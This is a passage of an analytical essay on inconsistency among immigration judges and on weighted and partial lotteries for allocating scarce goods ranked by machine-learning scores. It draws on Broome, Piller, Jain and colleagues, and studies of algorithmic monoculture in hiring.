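Some courts have been consistent without obviously being accurate. An older TRAC table, *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, shows that Atlanta's four judges denied between 79.2 and 82.5 percent of claims, while New York's 36 judges ranged from 9.5 to 91.6 percent. Atlanta was more consistent by this measure, but *Refugee Roulette* found that Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases there and 76 percent in Orlando, about 400 miles away. Applicants were not randomly assigned to cities, so the two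 groups may have differed, though Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees.

The fall in grant rates must also have made disagreement less common. If judges grant half of all claims, two randomly drawn judges could disagree on up to 50 percent of cases. At June's rate of 5.5 percent, the most they could disagree is

2 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.104

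or about 10 percent. A noise audit would probably record a great improvement since 2021, whether the courts had stopped approving false claims or started refusing real refugees. In 2007, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues noted that some refugee advocates opposed any effort to reduce disparities because officials might use it to impose "uniformly lower grant rates". There was already a precedent. The appeals board decided 37 percent of asylum appeals in the applicant's favor in fiscal 2001 and 13 percent the next year, after the attorney general began to remove members and let single members decide most cases.

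### In defense of some disagreement

The simplest reply to the case against noise is that reasonable judges can disagree. The law doesn't precisely define persecution, and two careful people may differ about whether a frightened witness is telling the truth. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* notes that equal justice doesn't require the same outcome for everyone, since the merits of cases differ. In a response to *Refugee Roulette*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and argued that people must sometimes learn to live with inconsistency, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

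Reasonable disagreement could explain a modest spread, but not a gap between 5 and 96 percent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also expected some variation, mostly from differing judgments about credibility, but thought it should stay within a fairly narrow range.

Another reply is that cases which look alike on paper may differ in ways the file omits, such as how an applicant answered a hard question. This can explain why one judge granted one Colombian's claim and refused another's, but not the gap between two Miami judges' grant rates, because random assignment gives both judges about the same share of convincing applicants. The reply works better as an objection to automation, because a machine that read only the file would be consistent but would wrongly ignore how convincing each applicant was.

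Disagreement also exposes errors. We know that at least one of the two New York judges was often wrong, but only because their grant rates differed. If every judge had granted 5 percent of Albanian claims, or if one program had decided them all, just as many people might have received wrong decisions, with no sign of it in the records. *Refugee Roulette* condemns the lottery but also depended on it, because without random assignment its critics could have attributed the gaps to differences between the cases.

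Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, defends assigning cases to judges by lot. He notes that courts punish a judge who flips a coin to decide a case, yet they assign cases by lottery among judges who would decide them differently, which has a similar effect on some litigants. He offers three justifications for the lottery: it gives everyone a fair chance at the best judges, who are scarce; it respects the mix of judges that the appointments process produced; and it creates a natural experiment on how judges decide. The second justification is weaker for immigration judges than for federal judges with life tenure. An administration can replace more than a third of the immigration bench within two years, so respecting the mix means letting asylum decisions depend on who won the last election.

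### Finding errors without a lottery

Defenders of consistency can accept that disagreement between judges is informative and still object to letting the outcome of a case depend on which judge is assigned. Courts could also detect disagreement by having two judges decide the same case without seeing each other's decision, as in a reserved sample. A panel could then settle the cases on which the two disagree, so that neither decision would stand merely because of random assignment.

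Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly proposed that the strictest and most lenient judges of each court discuss their differences and, if that didn't explain the gap, hear some cases together or in panels of three. They rejected quotas, such as requiring every judge to grant between 40 and 45 percent of claims, because nobody knows the right percentage and conditions in claimants' home countries change. Canada's refugee board took a milder approach in the late 1990s. It looked into the reasons when two regional offices' grant rates for claims from the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points.

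The extra work of duplicate hearings seems manageable. The courts made more than 14,000 asylum decisions in June 2026, so a second hearing in 5 percent of cases would add about 700 hearings a month, or roughly one for each judge. But outcomes for the other 95 percent of applicants would still depend on which judge they were assigned until the agency acted on the findings. An automated system could in principle do better. Every applicant would face the same rule, judges would independently decide a sample of the same cases, and a correction to the rule would apply to everyone at once. People already sent home under the old rule, however, would benefit only if the agency reopened their cases and could still find them.

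Duplicate review is a good answer to the argument that we need noise to find errors. However, two judges from the same bench may make the same mistake, and the problem grows if many institutions share one system. Duplicate review also can't measure how refusal affects an applicant's income, health or safety, because a second opinion doesn't show how that person would have fared under the other decision.

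### Chance that somebody chose

Separating accidental variation from deliberate randomization resolves some of the dispute. Asylum courts deliberately assign judges at random, for sensible reasons such as sharing out the work and preventing anyone from steering a case to a friendly judge. But the resulting variation in outcomes is accidental. Nobody decided that a Colombian in Miami should have a 5 percent chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another. The agency doesn't tell applicants these odds, limit the variation to doubtful cases, or plan to learn from the results.

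An agency that randomizes on purpose can give its reason in advance, restrict the draw to cases where the right decision is in real doubt or where the draw can only help, record each person's chances, and stop when it has its answer. By Sunstein's definition, such a draw isn't noise, because the agency wants the variation and can say why. Courts seem to recognize the difference when other officials use lotteries. Samaha found almost no cases in which a judge struck down an official decision for being deliberately random. Someone who challenged the 1969 Vietnam draft lottery argued that it wasn't random enough.

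Suppose the immigration courts gave 1 percent of refused applicants, chosen at random, a fresh hearing before a second judge, whose decision would stand if it was more favorable. At June's volume, about 130 people a month would get a second hearing. If the second judges granted 20 percent of these claims, about 26 more people a month would receive asylum. After a year, the courts would know the second judges' grant rate to within 2 percentage points, and they could look for what the reversed refusals had in common.

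People outside the sample could fairly complain that they deserved a second hearing too, and the government could object that some of the second judges' grants would be mistakes. But every refused applicant would have had the same known chance of a second hearing, and the draw would have left nobody worse off than under the existing rules. A lottery that refused some applicants whom a judge had found to qualify could be just as small and well documented, and it would give better evidence about the effects of refusal. But no gain in knowledge would justify it, because it would send people whom the court believed back to the danger they had fled.

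## The proposal to allocate scarce goods by weighted lottery

An employer with one job or a hospital with one kidney has to refuse somebody, however strong the candidates are. Asylum is different, because granting it to one refugee doesn't use up the protection that another needs, so scarcity can't excuse refusing people who qualify. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that always choosing the highest score is often unfair when goods are scarce. They propose a weighted lottery that gives everyone with a claim a chance, and gives people with stronger claims a better one. They propose it for fairness, but the lottery also produces evidence that an auditor can use.

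### From claims to chances

Jain and colleagues start from the idea of a claim. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to them as a matter of fairness. The claim may rest on need, merit or desert. Two patients who have waited equally long for a kidney both have a claim to it, and giving it to one doesn't cancel the other's claim.

A program can only estimate how strong each claim is. Its inputs may omit relevant facts, and two equally accurate models may rank the same people differently. In one census dataset that Jain and colleagues cite, 95 percent of people had recorded features that appeared among both high and low earners, so no model could reliably tell which group they belonged to.

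A fixed ranking gives some people the good and others nothing because of these small and possibly mistaken differences, and it does so each time the same people apply. An early refusal can also weaken later applications. For example, a patient who has had poor medical care may have a shorter life expectancy and so rank lower for the next treatment.

The philosopher John Broome supplied the theory behind the lottery. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness requires random selection. If two patients would benefit equally from a kidney, the total benefit is the same whether a doctor tosses a coin or simply picks one, yet the coin toss seems fairer.

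Broome's explanation is that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, a view Piller sets out in detail in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Two people who did equal work can split a payment equally, but two patients with equal claims to a kidney can't split it. Giving it to neither would treat them equally but waste the kidney, and Broome accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh fairness. A lottery is a compromise because it gives the patients equal chances but unequal results.

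Broome calls such a chance a "surrogate satisfaction". Jain and colleagues take this to mean that a chance is the next best thing to receiving the good. Piller rejects that reading when other philosophers offer it. He holds that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but doesn't partly satisfy the loser's claim. This seems right, since the patient who loses the toss still has no kidney, and a hospital that holds fair lotteries has no less reason to look for more donors.

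Broome thinks a claim that is slightly weaker than another should still get a chance. Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions: no claim may have a chance of zero, and a stronger claim must have a larger chance. Choosing the top score violates the first condition, and a lottery with equal chances violates the second.

### What the lottery costs

Suppose three people apply for one place, and their scores are their predicted probabilities of success. The scores add up to 1.80, so each person's chance of getting the place is their score divided by 1.80.

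| Applicant | Score | Chance of the place |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 34% |
| Second | 0.60 | 33% |
| Third | 0.58 | 32% |

The expected success rate is

(0.62² + 0.60² + 0.58²) / 1.80 = 0.600

compared with 0.620 for always choosing the first applicant. Over 100 such choices, the lottery would lead to about two fewer successes. Now suppose ten employers each offer one interview to one of these three people. With a shared ranking, the first applicant gets all ten interviews. With ten separate draws, the third applicant has only about a 2 percent chance of getting none.

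In response to the objection that a weighted lottery leads to fewer successes, Jain and colleagues argue that the loss may be illusory because the scores are uncertain. They are right if a difference of 0.02 is only noise. But if people who score 0.62 succeed more often than people who score 0.58, the loss is real, even though nobody can tell which applicants would have failed.

The cost is much larger when the scores are far apart or when many weak candidates apply.

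| Scores of the applicants | Top applicant's chance | Success rate, top score chosen | Success rate, weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 34% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One at 0.90, ninety at 0.10 | 9% | 0.90 | 0.17 |

In general, the lottery's expected success rate is the average score plus the ratio of the scores' variance to their average. When the scores are close, the variance is tiny and the weighted lottery is almost the same as an equal one. In the last row, the weak claims together have more weight than the strong one.

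The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it seems wrong. Jain and colleagues make a similar comparison with kidneys, where a lottery between patients with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 seems fair, but one between patients at 0.99 and 0.01 doesn't. Both lotteries lower the recipient's expected chance of survival by the same amount, 0.0098, so the total benefit can't explain why the second seems so much worse.

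Piller explains that there can be unfairness whether or not a lottery is held. Refusing to hold one takes away the weaker claimant's chance, while holding one risks satisfying the weaker claim over the stronger. When the claims are weighted 51 to 49, taking away the chance is worse. At 90 to 10, Piller thinks the risk is worse, so fairness itself favors giving the good to the stronger claimant without a lottery. Broome's theory doesn't specify how much stronger one claim must be for the risk to become worse.

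It also does not specify how to turn scores into weights. If an employer regards 0.50 as the minimum for the job and counts only the excess, the three scores above become 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and the chances change from 34, 33 and 32 percent to 40, 33 and 27. Some critics think such calculations are impossible. Piller replies that claims are sometimes easy to measure, such as when they depend on the hours each person worked on a shared task. Predicted success in a job is rarely that easy to measure.

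### Drawing lots only near the cut-off

Jain and colleagues respond to Hooker's objection with a partial lottery. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 250 places. The 125 with the highest scores get places, the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125, and the remaining 625 are rejected. Conall Boyle had presented a similar proposal to the Royal Statistical Society in 1997. In *Organizations selecting people*, he argued that organizations should treat candidates as equals when they are not measurably different.

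Jain and colleagues tested the partial lottery on Swiss records from 2003. The goal was to direct job-search help and training to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Of the 78,294 people in the records, none of whom received such help, 44 percent stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the share was 63.3 percent, averaged over three kinds of model. Drawing lots for half the places, as in the example above, lowered the share among those selected by only 0.8 percentage points.

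Another form of the proposal uses a lottery where models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 versions got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions selected them. With one type of model, this randomized 32 percent of the places with a loss of 0.2 points.

These small losses are encouraging, but they also reflect how poorly the models predicted. More than a third of the people they selected would have found work within a year anyway. If a model's scores were pure noise, replacing it with a lottery would lose nothing. An agency could therefore point to the small loss from its lottery when it should be collecting better data. A weighted lottery also preserves part of any bias in the scores, since people whose scores are too low get smaller chances than they should.

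In a partial lottery, a small change in score can still abruptly change the chances of selection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example from grant funding, where two proposals have an even chance at the last award. If a third proposal's score rises slightly and brings it into the tie, each proposal's chance becomes one in three. The paper proposes a lottery in which chances change gradually with scores. It also lists practical arguments for partial lotteries, such as saving reviewers from long debates over tiny differences.

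### When many institutions share one model

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the proposal, had earlier made a related argument with the law professor Deborah Hellman. They think one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people in purple shoelaces, doesn't necessarily wrong the people it rejects. But if every employer uses the same rule, people without purple shoelaces can't find work anywhere, and excluding them from such an important part of life needs a justification. A silly rule has none, and even a rule's usefulness to employers may not be enough.

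Suppose ten institutions each wrongly refuse 30 percent of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same qualified person is

0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. If they share one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 3 in 10. The average qualified person gets three refusals either way, but the shared model gives ten to some people and none to the rest.

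*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first evidence from a real vendor. The vendor, Pymetrics, built models that screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Most employers had their own models, but an applicant's results could be used for 330 days.

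The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each decision were independent at that rate, about 3 percent of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all four, and 0.02 percent of those who applied for ten would be rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10 and 4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found that far more people were rejected for every position than would be expected by chance.

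They then ran 495 models on 939 applicants. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to get the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The study doesn't show that the people rejected everywhere were qualified, and independent judges would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and rejections were close to independent. But those researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed a major reason for employers to agree. The excess at pymetrics therefore probably combines shared errors with real differences between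 applicants.

It may help if firms use different models. In a simulation of résumé screening, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many more applicants got no interview when all firms used the same language model than when they used different ones. Choosing different models from one company was only somewhat worse than choosing models at random.

### The same number of people without jobs

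Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 end up without one whether or not the firms share a model. Someone rejected by the first firm may still be hired by the next, because the people ranked higher may already have jobs. The ten-institution calculation instead assumes that each institution approves everyone above a fixed standard, so independent errors create more opportunities overall.

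Whether this reply works depends on the good. A lender with a fixed cut-off can approve more people, so a shared model does shut more people out. But those loans may not be scarce, and a second model or a human review could correct errors without turning a better applicant away. When the number of jobs is fixed, Hedden and Raghavan are right that sharing a model changes who is left out rather than how many.

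Interviews combine the two problems, because their number is limited and one person can have ten while another has none. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is usually worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. That seems too pessimistic if interviewers notice strengths the model missed, because spreading interviews among more applicants would then change who gets hired.

They also question whether fairness requires unequal chances, since perhaps the good should go to whoever has the strongest claim. They say that Broome gives no argument against this, but Piller finds one in Broome's 1984 paper. If lotteries were fair only for exactly equal claims, the slightest difference between claims would outweigh the fairness of a lottery, which is implausible if fairness matters much. Piller likes this argument but admits that it won't persuade someone who sees nothing fair about a lottery between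 unequal claims.

Even if people's chances should match their claims, removing randomness doesn't always make an allocation less fair. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if two people should have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving them 100 and 0 comes closer than giving them 50 and 50. This is a good objection to relying on accidental variation among institutions, but a weaker one to a lottery that an institution has carefully weighted. Jain and colleagues agree that accidental variation is no substitute for a weighted lottery, because human inconsistency doesn't give people chances that match their claims.

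### What to tell the losers

The highest-scoring applicant in the example above loses 66 percent of the time. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that an institution owes such a person a reason, and that equal chances aren't enough unless the loser could also easily have won. A fresh coin toss meets this condition, but deciding between two 50-year-olds by their numbers from a university admissions lottery does not if a different number would have sent the loser to another city and a different life.

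Spiekermann considers only equal claims, but the test also suggests a problem with heavily weighted lotteries, since someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance could not easily have won, unlike someone with a 32 percent chance. Institutions should also make separate draws. If ten employers reused the same random number for each applicant, an unlucky person could lose all ten lotteries, just as an applicant could be rejected by all ten if they shared a model.

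People don't always accept chance as a reason for a decision. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) notes the public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began to allocate school places by lottery. Saunders defends lotteries between equal claims because they exclude unjust influences, but that may not console a parent whose child lost the lottery.

The US government already runs a weighted lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the law caps these visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and applicants used to have equal chances. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives four entries to a worker in the highest of four wage levels and one entry to a worker in the lowest, according to the law firm Fragomen.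 If a worker with one entry had a 20 percent chance of being selected, a worker with four would have about a 59 percent chance.

The rule has the form that Jain and colleagues recommend, since higher-paid workers have better chances and every worker has some chance. But the Department of Homeland Security's aim is to favor higher-skilled and higher-paid workers, and that doesn't show that they have stronger claims. A lottery's weights can be precise and public but still depend on a disputed view of who deserves the good.

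### Scarce goods and legal entitlements

Most of the decisions in the earlier cases don't involve scarce goods. A disabled person who meets the legal definition is entitled to benefits however many others qualify, and a Medicare patient is entitled to covered treatment. Giving such a person a 60 percent chance of approval would violate their right 40 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues distinguish claims, which people hold relative to one another, from rights, which settle what an institution must do. They exclude criminal justice for a similar reason, because a court must judge each defendant separately.

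This limit rests on the argument about claims, not the argument about uncertainty. Bail algorithms' predictions are uncertain too, but uncertainty about whether someone has a right is a reason to look for more evidence rather than to draw lots. An apartment or a place in a training program is a better candidate for a lottery.

Governments can also create scarcity by limiting a budget. Oregon once allocated Medicaid coverage by lottery, an example that *Improving on a Lottery* (Fang, Ridder and Xie, 2025) mentions alongside charter schools and visas. A lottery may be the fairest way to distribute too few places, but that doesn't justify the government's decision to fund so few.

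### What an auditor can learn

In a weighted lottery, the auditor knows every applicant's chance of approval, so the inverse probability weighting from the lending example works here too. Fang and colleagues show that an agency using such data to improve its rule gets better results if it weights by chances estimated from the data rather than the exact chances in the design. The estimated chances also correct for accidental imbalances in the draw.

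How much an auditor learns depends on who enters the lottery. If all 1,000 applicants for the 250 training places have nearly equal chances, and about half later find work, the 95 percent margin of error for the effect of training is about 7 percentage points. The partial lottery, which reduces expected success the least, is also the least informative. It compares only 125 winners with 125 losers, so the margin is about 12 points, and it gives no direct evidence about the 125 people who were sure of a place or the 625 who had no chance.

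Agencies can choose a design between these extremes. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) finds that a program can often keep 90 percent of the benefit of targeting the neediest people with less than twice the sample of an ordinary randomized trial. For programs with waiting lists, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose randomly assigning people to faster or slower queues, with chances that depend on their risk scores. They illustrate this with data from a US housing program. If the timing of applications is unrelated to people's circumstances, the agency can compare those who got housing with those who didn't. Otherwise, it can use the queue as an instrument, like the choice of patent examiner, to estimate the effect only for people whose housing depended on their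 queue.

An agency can also use what it learns without ending the lottery. Fang and colleagues propose shifting the chances toward people who benefit more, with a penalty for moving far from the original lottery. In their basic formula, a person's odds of getting the good are multiplied by

e^(gain / λ)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose everyone starts with a 50 percent chance. With λ at 0.5, someone whose probability of finding work would rise by 0.2 gets odds of 1.49 to 1, or a 60 percent chance, before any adjustment for the number of places. Nobody's chance falls to zero, so the agency can keep learning.

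However, if many institutions hold separate lotteries for the same kind of good, each lottery provides less evidence about the effects of going without it. Someone who loses one employer's lottery will often win another's, so comparing winners with losers mostly measures the effect of getting one job instead of another.
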